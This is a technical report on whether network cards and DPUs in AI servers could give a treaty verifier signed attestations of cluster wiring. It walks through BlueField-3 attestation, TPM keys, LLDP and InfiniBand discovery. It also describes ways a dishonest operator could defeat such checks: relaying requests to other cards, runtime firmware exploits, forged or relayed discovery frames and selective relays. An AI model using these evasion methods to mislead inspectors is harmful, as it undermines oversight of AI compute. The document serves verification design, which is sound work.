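# Smart NICs and DPUs as witnesses of how AI servers are connected

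## The claim to be checked and the parts of an AI server's network

Companies train and run large AI models on clusters of accelerators, chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs that do the arithmetic. A server often holds eight accelerators and connects to the rest of its cluster through network interface cards (NICs). Some NICs, sold as smart NICs or data processing units (DPUs), have their own processor cores, memory and operating system. Some of these can sign a statement about their identity and firmware with a key that the server's main processor cannot read.

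Signed statements from inside a cluster could help an outsider check a claim about it. Suppose the operator of a data centre declares that a hall holds accelerators in groups of 128, with no fast link between groups. The operator is the *prover*, the party whose cluster is under inspection. The *verifier* is a regulator, treaty body or auditor who wants evidence for the declaration. The verifier wants to know whether the wiring between the accelerators matches the declaration, and how large a cluster that wiring forms. An inspector could trace the cables in the hall, but a technician could move one the next morning. The network cards stay in place all year. If a card could report which switch port its cable leads to, in a form the prover cannot alter, it could serve as a *witness*, a device whose signed report the verifier relies on.

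This would cover only part of what a verifier needs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that no undeclared uses exist. It divides the second task into accounting for known data centres and ruling out hidden ones. Network cards can help with known data centres, but they are little help with hidden ones, because the verifier would get no responses from the cards inside them.

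### Why the wiring matters

Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data. In the common arrangement known as data parallelism, each group of accelerators processes its own share of the training data and computes gradients, the proposed corrections to the model's parameters. After every batch, the groups average their gradients before continuing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per gradient, each group of 128 accelerators must send about 810 GB and receive as much every 6.2 seconds, or roughly 131 GB/s in each direction. When the same group answers users' requests (inference), it mostly takes in text. Even at 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, this is only 85 KB/s, about 1.5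 million times less. A cap on the bandwidth between groups could therefore block training without impeding inference. The gap is smaller for newer training methods that send a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often. Scher and Thiergart's adjustment for these methods, which they call rough, lowers the training figure to 13.1 MB/s, some 150 times the inference figure. Their illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s would still slow such training about a hundredfold.

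Scher and Thiergart would check such a cap with inspections and security cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would confine any cluster larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" (the H100 is an NVIDIA GPU of 2022) to monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if the bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, which is more than internet connections outside data centres reach. They also count as one cluster if they work on a job together or are in the same place. Because of that last clause, the wiring inside a building hardly matters under the treaty, whereas it determines compliance with a cap on links between groups. Under the treaty, evidence about links would mostly help with chips at separate sites.

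### Inside an eight-GPU server

*Components*, part of NVIDIA's published reference designs, specifies a server built around the HGX B300, a board with eight GPUs. The server's main processors and their operating system are called the *host*. The host starts jobs, feeds data to the GPUs, and runs the software of whoever uses the server, either the operator or a *tenant* who rents it. PCI Express (PCIe), the standard bus inside a server, connects the host, the GPUs and the network cards. The eight GPUs together have 2.3 TB of memory. The draft treaty also sets a memory limit of 1.28 TB, so this server would count as a covered cluster even without a network connection.

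*Scale-up links* connect the GPUs directly to each other. Here they consist of NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and the NVSwitch chips that route its traffic. Data on these links does not pass through any network card, and the links are far faster than any card in the server.

The *scale-out network* joins accelerators in different servers, over Ethernet or over InfiniBand, a rival standard common in supercomputers. Engineers also call it the back-end, compute or east-west network. The B300 server has eight cards for this network, one per GPU. Each card runs at up to 800 Gb/s, 32 times the draft treaty's bandwidth limit. In the DGX B300, the eight-GPU server that NVIDIA sells under its own name, these cards connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe. Each card's cable runs to a *leaf switch*, the first switch that a server's traffic reaches, and spine switches carry traffic between leaf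 switches. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* recommends splitting each 800 Gb/s port into two 400 Gb/s links that run to different leaf switches, which gives each server sixteen links to the scale-out network.

The *front-end network*, or north-south network, connects the server to users, storage and the systems that manage the cluster. In this design, the server joins it through one NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPU, which has two 400 Gb/s links to different switches. A separate, slower management network connects to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, and to a management port on the DPU.

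NVIDIA's *Networking Logical Architecture* gives the design's range as 4 to 128 servers. With 128 servers, 1,024 GPUs depend on about 2,300 fast links between cards and switches, and a verifier would have to know where each link goes.

How a cluster is connected can also change. NVIDIA considers the scale-out network optional for a cluster meant purely for inference. It warns that a cluster without one cannot train models, but adds that the owner can retrofit one later, with downtime and reconfiguration. An operator could therefore truthfully declare an inference-only cluster and have a training cluster some months afterwards. A witness that stays in the server is appealing in large part because the verifier can repeat the check every day.

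### NICs, DPUs and SuperNICs

*A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri et al., 2024) describes three generations of network card. A traditional NIC has fixed circuits that put outgoing data into frames, send them and unpack the frames that arrive. An offload NIC adds hardware for routine tasks such as computing checksums and maintaining connections, but users cannot run their own programs on it. A smart NIC has general-purpose processor cores and can run its own operating system, such as Ubuntu Linux, independently of the host's. The survey acknowledges that the industry has no agreed definition of a smart NIC. This report follows the survey in using "DPU" as another name for one. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to BlueField similarly describes its DPU as a fast network interface combined with programmable Arm cores.

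"SuperNIC" is an NVIDIA term for a card that carries traffic between accelerators in different servers. The term describes the card's role, and NVIDIA sells two product lines under it, BlueField-3 and ConnectX-8. Cisco describes an H200 server with nine BlueField-3 cards, eight sold as SuperNICs for the scale-out network and one sold as a DPU for the front end. NVIDIA lists 8 Arm cores for that SuperNIC model, while its table of tested platforms lists 16 cores and a built-in management controller for the DPU. A verifier who knows only that a cluster uses SuperNICs therefore knows little about what the cards can attest, and should ask for the model number and operating mode.

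### Remote attestation

*Remote attestation* is a procedure that lets a device prove to a distant party what it is and what firmware it runs. For this to work, the manufacturer gives each device a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Each time the device starts, its first code must also compute a cryptographic hash of the next piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short string that changes if even one bit of the input changes. A hash of firmware or settings taken in this way is called a *measurement*.

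1. The verifier picks a fresh random number and sends it to the device.
2. The device puts the random number together with its measurements and signs the whole with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature, then follows the chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier already holds.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes of firmware versions that it has decided to accept.

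The random number keeps the prover from recording a good reply and replaying it later, because the old reply would contain the wrong number. The certificates show that a genuine device signed the reply, and the reference values show which firmware the device had loaded.

All this depends on a *root of trust*, the hardware and first code that nothing earlier has measured, and on the private key staying private. Scher and Thiergart, discussing chips that would attest to their own location, identify the key as the main security issue, since anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Anyone who extracts a card's key could likewise falsify what the card reports about its wiring. A matching hash shows only that the firmware is the version the verifier expected, not that it is free of bugs.

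Mechanisms of this kind are already common in AI servers. NVIDIA's parts list for the B300 server calls for a TPM 2.0 module and support for SPDM. The module is a chip that stores measurements of the host's start-up, and SPDM is a protocol that components inside a server use to authenticate themselves and report measurements. BlueField also has its own certificates and measurements.

### The attachment statement

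A standard attestation report covers firmware and settings but not cabling. To learn about wiring, the verifier also needs an *attachment statement*, a signed statement that a given port of a given card is connected at a given time to a given port of a given neighbour (the device at the other end of the cable). The statement could have the following fields.

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
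| Card identity | Serial number, or a hash of the card's certified public key | Ties the statement to one physical card |
| Card port | The port, or the half of a split port | Separates the links of a card that has several |
| Neighbour identity | Name or key of the switch or card at the far end | Shows what the server connects to |
| Neighbour port | Port number on that device | Places the server in the cluster, and exposes two cards that report the same port |
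| Time | When the card observed the link | Dates the observation |
| Random number | The number that the verifier sent | Rules out the replay of an old statement |
| Signature | Computed over all the other fields | Lets the verifier detect any later change |

Such a statement might read, "Port 1 of card A connects to port 37 of leaf switch 4 at 14:05, in answer to this random number." The card already holds its own identity and port number, but it has to receive the neighbour's over the cable, so those two fields need the most care. The signing key must be usable only by the attested firmware, because any other program with access to it could fill in the fields with any values.

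With one statement per link, the verifier can draw a map and compare it with the prover's declaration. The map ends at the leaf switches because a network card does not observe the cables between switches. Two groups of servers that plug into different leaf switches are separate only if no path joins those switches higher in the network. To learn how large the cluster is, the verifier therefore needs similar statements from the switches, or some other evidence about them.

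### Four premises

The network card is an attractive place for a witness. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a NIC can directly observe data passing through it to the wider network, is typically simpler than a main processor and so has less to attack, and sits on a natural security boundary. *TNIC* (2025), a research design, places a root of trust in the card because the security features of host processors vary, and a card can work the same way with any of them.

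To get from there to a conclusion about a cluster, the verifier has to accept four premises.

1. The card is genuine and runs known firmware.
2. The card observes its link truthfully, so that the neighbour in the statement is the device really at the other end.
3. All the traffic that the accelerators exchange with the outside passes through attested cards.
4. The prover cannot control what the card reports.

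If any one of them fails, the argument fails. A counterfeit card, or a genuine one with altered firmware, can sign any statement. A genuine card with sound firmware can still sign a false name if the device at the far end supplies one. If a path is missing, the map can be wrong even when every statement is true, because two servers share a link that no attested card touches. The DGX B300's motherboard, for example, has an ordinary 10 Gb/s Ethernet port for host management, separate from the SuperNICs and the DPUs. That is a small fraction of 800 Gb/s, but about 95 times the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart's low-bandwidth training run would need.

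Smaller doubts also add up. A verifier who is 90% confident in each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. The premises are probably not independent, because a prover who controls the card may be able to change its firmware and its observation of the link together.

Control by the prover is also the point on which a verifier's needs differ most clearly from manufacturers' aims. *SADRA* (2026), a design for access control in data centres, cites BlueField and Amazon's AWS Nitro as deployed systems that isolate security-critical functions from the host's software, and it claims that such cards resist tampering under an "untrusted-host model". The adversary in that model is the host, which a cloud company may have rented to a stranger. NVIDIA makes the same assumption in BlueField Astra, a newer design that connects the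 DPU to the SuperNICs. The cloud provider programs the network's settings through the DPU, and tenants cannot change them. In an inspection of that provider's cluster, the prover is the provider itself, which controls those settings.

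## How a DPU proves its identity and firmware

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU that connects the B300 server to its front-end network, can already prove that NVIDIA made it and which firmware it loaded when it last started. That is most of what the first premise requires. But the card has no ready-made way to prove which program on its Arm cores wrote a particular message. Attachment statements would come from a program on those cores, so a verifier who wants them needs more than the attestation NVIDIA ships.

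### Six certificates

BlueField-3 contains a NIC, Arm cores that usually run Linux, and a platform security controller (PSC). The PSC is a security processor that stores the measurements of the NIC and the Arm cores.

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6.

- L1, L2 and L3 come with the card's firmware image and lead down from NVIDIA's certificate authority.
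- NVIDIA adds L4 during production, in write-protected memory. It can serve as the card's permanent identity.
- The card creates L5 each time it starts. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first mutable firmware, meaning the first code that an update can replace.
- The card also creates L6 at each start. L6 contains a hash of the runtime firmware, and its private key signs the measurements.

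The verifier should obtain NVIDIA's root certificate separately, because a prover could build a convincing chain under a root of its own.

L5 and L6 follow a method called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), which makes each stage's key depend on that stage's code. In the usual form of DICE, the chip contains a random secret that only its unchangeable first code can read. Before this code starts the next stage, it hashes that stage's code and computes a new secret:

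*next secret = F(current secret, hash of the next stage's code)*

F is a one-way function, so the next stage cannot compute the earlier secret from its own. The first code then blocks access to its own secret until the next reset. The new stage's key pair is derived from the new secret, and the earlier stage uses its key to sign a certificate containing the new public key and the hash. The keys stay the same at every start unless the code changes.

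If an operator loads altered runtime firmware, the stage before it computes a different hash, so the altered firmware gets a different secret and an L6 certificate with the wrong hash. Reusing an old L6 certificate does not help, because the altered firmware cannot derive the matching private key. An attack on the first mutable firmware is more serious, because whoever controls that code knows its secret and can compute the keys of any runtime firmware they want to claim. NVIDIA would have to release a corrected version, which would change the hash in L5, and the verifier would then reject cards that still show the old hash.

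### Querying the card

BlueField-3 answers attestation requests over SPDM. NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* lists the commands its devices support. A typical exchange uses them in this order.

1. GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS settle the protocol version and the cryptography, here SHA-384 hashes and signatures on the P-384 elliptic curve.
2. GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE fetch the certificate chain.
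3. CHALLENGE makes the card sign a random number, which proves that it holds the private key of the last certificate.
4. GET_MEASUREMENTS makes it sign its measurements together with another random number.

NVIDIA uses SPDM 1.1. The standard has since moved on, and DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) is version 1.4.0.

These messages travel between components inside the server, where an outside verifier has no connection. The verifier can instead use the card's own management controller, which it reaches through Redfish, a web interface for managing servers. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes two targets for requests: the PSC, which holds the measurements of the NIC and the Arm cores, and an external root of trust, which holds those of the management controller. The verifier's software downloads the target's certificate chain and sends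 a request with a 32-byte random number. The controller opens a task, and the software collects the signed result when the task is complete. A BlueField-3 model without its own controller would need another route, such as the server's controller.

The operator normally holds the password to this interface, so it can refuse or delay a request. It also knows when the verifier makes a request, because each one creates an entry in the controller's event log. But it cannot edit the response, because OpenBMC, an open-source project for management controllers, defines the Redfish command so that the signature covers both the random number and the measurements.

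An operator could pass the verifier's request to a different genuine card. Suppose the verifier wants to check the card in server 12, whose firmware the operator has altered. The operator forwards the request to an unaltered BlueField-3 in a storeroom, which returns a valid signature and the right hashes. To catch this, the verifier needs a list, compiled during an inspection, of which L4 certificate belongs to which server. Even with that list, someone could later move the card without the verifier noticing, because the reply doesn't show which server the card is in.

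### The eleven measurements

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* defines eleven entries. The last column shows whether NVIDIA publishes a reference value for comparison.

| Entries | Content | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version number of the measurement format | Yes |
| 2–4 | Hashes of the PSC, NIC and Arm firmware | Yes |
| 5–6 | Hashes of the rollback counters for the NIC and the Arm cores | No |
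| 7–10 | Hashes of the security configuration of the NIC, the Arm cores, the PSC's first mutable code and the PSC's runtime firmware | No |
| 11 | Device identifier: numbers for the vendor, device and subsystem | Yes |

Rollback counters are meant to stop anyone from installing older firmware. NVIDIA's signature on an older version is still valid, so without a counter an operator could install one with a known security hole and exploit it.

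None of the eleven entries identifies a cable, a port or a neighbouring device. The nine hashes are 64 bytes each, the format version takes four bytes, and the device identifier takes 50, of which nine carry information and the rest are zeros. One of the configuration hashes might conceivably cover a port setting, but it still wouldn't reveal the wiring, because a technician can move a cable to another switch without changing any setting on the card.

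The device identifier gives only the card's model, so two cards of the same model may well report the same value. The verifier has to use the certificates to tell individual cards apart.

NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* gives a longer list of measurements for ConnectX-8, the SuperNIC in the B300 server's scale-out network. The device reports its firmware versions and security version numbers as plain numbers. It also reports an identifier unique to the device and whether anyone has applied a debug token, a signed permission that can unlock debugging functions or debug firmware. The report is easier to read than BlueField-3's, but it also has no entry for the neighbour.

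### Which cards support it

BlueField-3 attestation probably works now. An older version of NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* included the note "Support will be available in a future release," but the newest version, 6.0, does not. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, the release notes for the card's management controller, also lists SPDM attestation over Redfish for the "BlueField NIC" as an addition. The note's removal doesn't confirm that support has been released, so a verifier should test attestation on a real card with the firmware that the prover uses.

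NVIDIA's documentation is less clear about attestation on BlueField-4, the next generation. The datasheet of June 2026 lists device attestation with SPDM 1.1 and 1.2 among the hardware features, but refers readers to the release notes for what is available. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, part of version 6.0 of the attestation documentation, lists BlueField-3 and three generations of ConnectX as supported devices, but not BlueField-4. BlueField-4 combines ConnectX-9 networking with a 64-core Grace processor. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* documents a DICE chain for the network part, but the attestation documentation has no equivalent for the Grace processor, where a program that reads the link state would more naturally run.

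### Reference values

NVIDIA publishes its reference values in CoRIM files. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, a manifest consists of one or more modules with reference claims about a device's hardware and firmware. For BlueField-3, one module covers the NIC firmware and another covers the PSC and Arm firmware. A manifest may be signed or unsigned. A verifier should accept only signed ones, because otherwise the prover could supply a manifest that matches its own altered firmware.

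Anyone can query NVIDIA's public service for these files, so a verifier can do the comparison without the operator's help. *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page from the internet standards body IETF, shows how to list the available manifests and gives sample names, including one for a specific firmware version and model of ConnectX-7.

The verifier has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the card and, by its own description, acts as both its endorser, certifying its key, and its reference value provider, declaring which firmware hashes are good. That may satisfy a regulator checking a cloud company, but it might not satisfy a government checking a rival's data centres if it suspects that the rival could put pressure on NVIDIA. BlueField-3 can store customers' certificate chains alongside NVIDIA's, so a treaty body could in principle install its own. However, the Redfish interface supports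 only NVIDIA's chain, and a second certificate would not show what the firmware does. To establish that, the verifier would need the source code and a way to confirm that it compiles to firmware with the published hash.

Six of the eleven measurements have no reference value, probably because the correct value differs from card to card. NVIDIA calls all six "instance-based", which suggests this. NVIDIA can publish a single firmware hash for thousands of cards with the same firmware, but a hash of per-card settings would need an entry for every card and a new one after each permitted change. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest*, an older page, says that manifests include only measurements that affect a device's security. That is unlikely to explain these omissions, since four of the six are hashes of security configurations.

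The verifier could record these six hashes when it first inspects a card and investigate any later change. This works only if the card was in a sound state at that first inspection. It also produces false alarms, because a legitimate update may advance a rollback counter, and the verifier cannot tell from the new hash whether the counter went up by one or someone reset it. NVIDIA could make the check easier by reporting the settings themselves, as ConnectX-8 does for some of its settings.

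### From attested firmware to a signed attachment statement

To produce an attachment statement, a program on the Arm cores, here called the *link agent*, would have to read the NIC's data about the device at the other end of the link, add the verifier's random number and sign the result. The verifier has to know that the link agent, and not some other program, made the signature.

The link agent can't use the L6 key to sign its attachment statement directly, because none of the supported SPDM commands signs text chosen by the caller. The caller does choose the random number in GET_MEASUREMENTS, so the agent could put a hash of the statement there and get the card's signature on it. But the card signs whatever number it receives, so the operator could do the same with a false statement. The signature would prove that the card is genuine, but not where the statement came from.

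The card already has a better place for the key. NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE* describes a firmware TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most servers. It runs on BlueField-3's Arm cores in a protected area that Linux cannot read. The TPM's stored data passes through a Linux program to reach the card's flash memory, but encryption and replay protection prevent Linux from reading the data or substituting an older copy. An administrator has to turn on the TPM in the card's start-up menu.

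A TPM has registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

*new value = hash(old value, new measurement)*

The final value depends on every measurement and their order. A TPM can also restrict a key so that it works only while certain registers have certain values. If each start-up stage extends a register with a hash of the next stage, up to and including the link agent, the TPM can hold a signing key that works only after the approved software has started.

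NVIDIA already does much of this on its InfiniBand switches. NVIDIA's *TPM*, from the switch manual, describes how the switch's start-up code measures the platform firmware, the boot loader and the Linux kernel into TPM registers. A DPU would need the same procedure, extended to the file system and the link agent. NVIDIA's description of the card's TPM includes neither such measurements nor a certificate that ties the TPM's keys to the L1–L6 chain. Without that certificate, the verifier cannot tell a key inside the card's TPM from a key on the operator's laptop. One way to connect them would be to add a twelfth measurement, a hash of the TPM's public identity key, which the L6 key would sign along with the other eleven.

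With these additions, the verifier could check the earlier example, "Port 1 of card A connects to port 37 of leaf switch 4", as follows.

| Step | What the verifier checks | Status on BlueField-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 to L4 lead from NVIDIA's root certificate to card A | Ships |
| 2 | L5 and L6 contain acceptable firmware hashes | Ships |
| 3 | The L6 key has signed the measurements and a fresh random number | Documented, with support apparently recent |
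| 4 | The firmware hashes match NVIDIA's signed manifest | Ships |
| 5 | A twelfth measurement identifies the card's TPM | To be built |
| 6 | The TPM certifies a signing key that works only with the approved kernel, file system and link agent | TPM ships; start-up measurements and key policy to be built |
| 7 | That key has signed the attachment statement and the verifier's random number | Link agent to be built |

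The random number also reduces the need to trust the card's clock. If the verifier sends the number at 14:04 and receives the signed statement at 14:06, the link agent must have signed it in those two minutes.

Suppose the operator installs a modified link agent that always reports leaf switch 9. At the next start, the register gets a different value, so the TPM blocks use of the approved key. The operator can create a new key for the modified agent, but the TPM's certificate for that key would show different conditions of use, so the verifier would reject it in step 6.

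Most of the missing parts require only ordinary engineering. The cryptography exists, and operators already run broadly similar software on their DPUs. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its open-source NCX Infra Controller describes an agent on every managed BlueField card that fetches its configuration from the operator's servers and reports on the card's health. The controller also installs the card's operating system and firmware. A link agent could run alongside this one, but the verifier would have to approve the complete software image and every update, whereas today the operator decides what to install. Establishing the TPM's identity is harder for anyone outside NVIDIA, because adding a twelfth measurement requires new firmware from NVIDIA.

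### Firmware at start-up and firmware now

A random number in the request proves that the card signed its response recently, but not that it took the measurements recently. SPDM has an optional capability for devices that recompute their measurements on request. NVIDIA's list of supported capabilities includes certificates, challenges and signed measurements, but not this one, so a verifier should assume that the measurements date from the card's last start.

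If a card starts with approved firmware and the operator later exploits a bug in it to take control of the running code, the card can still pass every check. When the verifier sends a fresh random number, the card returns a valid signature over the hashes recorded at startup. Recomputing the hashes would not necessarily reveal the attack, because an attacker can often change a program's behaviour by altering its data in memory without changing its code.

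The Linux system on the Arm cores is more exposed than the firmware, and under current practice an operator could tamper with it without exploiting a bug. NVIDIA says that administrators of the NCX Infra Controller can log in to a DPU over SSH, a protocol for remote command lines, to investigate problems. An administrator with full rights could alter the link agent in memory, or give it false neighbour data, without affecting any register that the TPM checks. The TPM would then sign a false statement with the approved key.

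The approved image would therefore have to shut the operator out while it runs by blocking remote logins and debugging, verifying every file before use and refusing unapproved programs. Linux can also extend a TPM register each time it starts a program, which would leave a record of anything added after start-up. For firmware, the debug-token entry on ConnectX-8 similarly shows whether anyone has applied a debug token since the last reset and whether one is in use now.

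A verifier could also demand a restart at a random time and ask for an attachment statement right after it. The restart removes altered code from memory but interrupts the server's connection through that card. An operator with a reliable exploit can run it again, perhaps automatically within seconds of the restart, and the hashes will still match.

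## How a card learns what it is plugged into

The second premise is that the card observes its link accurately. The card learns its neighbour's identity over the cable, so this depends on how network devices identify themselves to each other and on what an operator can put between them.

### Discovery on Ethernet

Ethernet devices identify themselves through the Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP), an IEEE standard since 2005. *Link Layer Discovery* (Congdon, 2002), an early proposal for the standard, describes the protocol as essentially one-way. Each device periodically sends a short frame out of every port on which LLDP is active and listens on the same ports for frames from other devices, but it does not acknowledge the frames it receives. If a card's cable leads to port 37 of leaf switch 4, the switch sends a frame out of that port and the card stores the contents.

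| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Chassis ID | Identifies the sending device |
| Port ID | Identifies the port that the frame left from |
| Time to live | Number of seconds for which the receiver should keep the entry |
| Optional fields | Port description, system name and description, capabilities, management address |

The chassis ID and port ID would supply the neighbour fields of an attachment statement. According to Nokia's documentation, a device can define both in several ways. A chassis ID may be a hardware address, or just a name that an administrator typed in. The verifier therefore needs a list, made during an inspection, that matches each identifier to a physical switch.

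According to Avaya's *LLDP configuration*, the IEEE recommends one frame every 30 seconds and a time to live of 120 seconds. A card may keep an entry for two minutes after the last frame, during which a technician could move the cable. The verifier's random number does not prove that the entry is current, because the LLDP frame does not contain that number and may be much older than the card's signature. The statement should therefore include the time the last frame arrived.

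LLDP frames go to the address 01:80:c2:00:00:0e. Wireshark's *Link Layer Discovery Protocol (LLDP, IEEE 802.1AB)* places it in a range the IEEE reserves for protocols confined to a single local network. Ordinary switches do not forward these frames, so a card normally receives them only from the device at the other end of its cable. However, a device that ignores this convention can forward an LLDP frame any distance.

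### Discovery on InfiniBand

On InfiniBand, a program called the subnet manager maps the network by sending queries. At first no port has an address, so each query has to list the ports to take, one per step. O'Reilly's *Packet Routing During Discovery* calls these queries "directed-route" packets. The manager queries the nearest device, learns how many ports it has, and then sends queries through each port to the devices one step further on.

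A reply contains the device's GUID, a 64-bit identifier normally assigned by the manufacturer, and the number of the port on which the query arrived. A single query sent one step down the cable can therefore fill both neighbour fields. According to Oracle's documentation, its discovery command outputs the same information for a complete network: nodes, links, port numbers and GUIDs.

A link agent, the program on the card that would write attachment statements, could query its neighbour as soon as the verifier's request arrived, so the information would be fresher than on Ethernet. But the reply is unsigned, and a device can put any GUID in it. InfiniBand has a management key, a secret that restricts who may configure a port. Cisco describes a lease period after which the key's protection can lapse, and any subnet manager may then read the key and set a new one. The key helps prevent accidental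 interference from a second manager, but it gives an outside verifier nothing to check, and the prover runs the subnet manager anyway.

### Where the messages reach a DPU

NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes a BlueField-3 placed between the host and the network. The card appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host cannot access the DPU's management functions. A routing service on the card's Arm cores exchanges routes directly with the leaf switch. A link agent on the same cores could receive LLDP frames before any software on the host does. Depending on its settings, the NIC firmware may also process LLDP frames, so the approved configuration would have to specify which component receives them.

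Many cards, including ConnectX-8, the SuperNIC in the B300 server, have no Arm cores for such a program. ConnectX-8's LLDP frames go to either the NIC firmware or the host's operating system. NVIDIA's UFM Cable Validation Tool, for example, requires an LLDP program on Ethernet servers. Anyone who controls the host can edit what that program reports. For these cards, NVIDIA would have to make the NIC firmware do the link agent's work, since the card measures that firmware at start-up.

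### How operators compare wiring with a plan

Operators already collect most of this data to find their own mistakes, since a technician who connects thousands of cables will get some wrong. NVIDIA's *Cable Validation* describes a tool that checks LLDP data and the switches' tables of hardware addresses against a list of intended cables in Nautobot, an inventory database. NVIDIA warns that a working link may still lead to the wrong host or port. For some GPU trays, the tool also requires an LLDP port description with exactly two values, the chassis name and the cable lane, such as "gpu-tray-01 C1-2-L1".

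NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* has the operator compare the network with a topology file when the cluster is first built, and suggests repeating the comparison periodically as maintenance. The UFM tool sorts the errors it finds into types, which NVIDIA lists as a wrong neighbour, the right neighbour on the wrong port, an unknown neighbour, and a cable that is not in the plan.

A verifier could ask for the same topology file as the prover's declaration and make the same comparison. The difficulty is that the operator writes the plan, runs the software that collects the reports, and can tag any link so that the Nautobot check skips it. These tools also do not always take their data from the card's end of the cable. For racks with its GB200 and GB300 systems, NVIDIA says that neighbour information for external InfiniBand links must come only from the switch side. A verifier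 who wanted data from the card about those links would need different software.

### Forged and relayed links

The best evidence on how discovery fails comes from research on software-defined networks, in which a central program called the controller sets the forwarding rules of all the switches. To find links, the controller sends switch A an LLDP frame to forward out of port 2. Switch B receives the frame on port 1 and passes it to the controller, which records a link from port 2 on A to port 1 on B. A card has to identify a single neighbour rather than map links between switches, but it relies on the same kind of frame.

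In *Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2015) analysed eight controllers and found that all accepted false links. They tested their attacks in an emulated network and on a small set of real switches. In one experiment, a compromised computer attached to two switches passed frames between them, and the Floodlight controller recorded a direct link that did not exist. The controller then sent users' traffic along the false link, where the compromised computer could read it.

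*Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known attacks into four classes. The last column shows how much it helps for the controller to authenticate its discovery frames.

| Class | What happens | Does authentication stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A host sends an invented frame, or a switch falsely reports receiving one | It stops the invented frame, but not the false report |
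| Replay | A host stores a genuine frame and sends it later from elsewhere | Only if each frame contains a fresh value |
| Relay | A device passes a genuine frame on to a different place | No |
| Altered forwarding rules | A switch forwards the frame when it should return it to the controller | No |

Relaying works because the frame is genuine and passes through unchanged. *sOFTDP* (2017), a proposal for a more secure discovery protocol, notes that relaying also works on LLDP frames with a keyed authentication code. Hong and colleagues had tried to detect relays by looking for ordinary computer traffic on a port that supposedly leads to a switch. They conceded that a relay that sends no traffic of its own behaves like part of a cable, and suggested that physical measurements might be needed to find it.

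A false map can also look normal. Chen, La Porta and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning*, used altered forwarding rules to attack five controllers and nine discovery protocols, and succeeded against all of them. The controller records where a discovery frame starts and comes back, but not what lies between. In a simulated network of 36 nodes, the false map was 92% similar to the real one, yet it drew over 60% more traffic flows past the attacker's listening point. A verifier who checks only whether a map is plausible would probably accept this one.

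The 2026 paper also proposes a defence in which the controller randomises the discovery packets and makes some of them look like ordinary traffic. A relay then cannot pick out the discovery packets, so it must either interfere with all traffic, which people would notice, or let the disguised packets through and be detected. On a network with 252 links, the system detected a malicious relay after a median of 4.06 seconds. But the design assumes an honest controller, and in an inspection the prover runs the controller.

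The prover also has other advantages over the attackers in these papers. Those attackers control a few machines or switches in someone else's network, while the prover owns the switches and cables and can install purpose-built equipment. The most useful device for a dishonest prover would be a *selective relay*, which passes discovery frames to the declared switch and sends the accelerators' data somewhere else. An attachment statement based on plain LLDP would then name leaf switch 4 even though none of the training traffic goes there.

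### Device certificates and port authentication

IEEE 802.1AR defines a secure device identity, made up of a private key in the device and a certificate for the matching public key. The manufacturer installs the initial identity, and the owner may add others. A switch with such an identity could prove it to a card, much as BlueField-3 uses its L4 certificate to prove its identity to a verifier. This would rule out an invented neighbour, provided the switch signs a fresh value each time.

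Existing attestation schemes are mostly about devices, so they do not show where a cable goes. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) sorts hardware-based schemes by whether they attest one node at a time or a group of nodes.

IEEE 802.1X controls access to a switch port. The switch blocks ordinary traffic until the attached device authenticates itself to a central server, often with a certificate. The server can also authenticate itself to the device, but the switch only relays these messages. A card that completes the procedure therefore has evidence that it reached the right server, which the operator normally runs, but no evidence of which switch it is attached to.

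802.1X also does not cryptographically tie a device's hardware address to its credentials, as Skowyra, Xu and colleagues (2018) note in *Effective Topology Tampering Attacks and Defenses in Software-Defined Networks*. Without further protection, a frame sent after login carries no proof that it came from the device that logged in.

### Link encryption

MACsec, standardised as IEEE 802.1AE, provides that protection. The two ends of a link agree on secret keys, and each then encrypts and authenticates the frames it sends to the other. If someone changes a frame on the way, the receiver rejects it.

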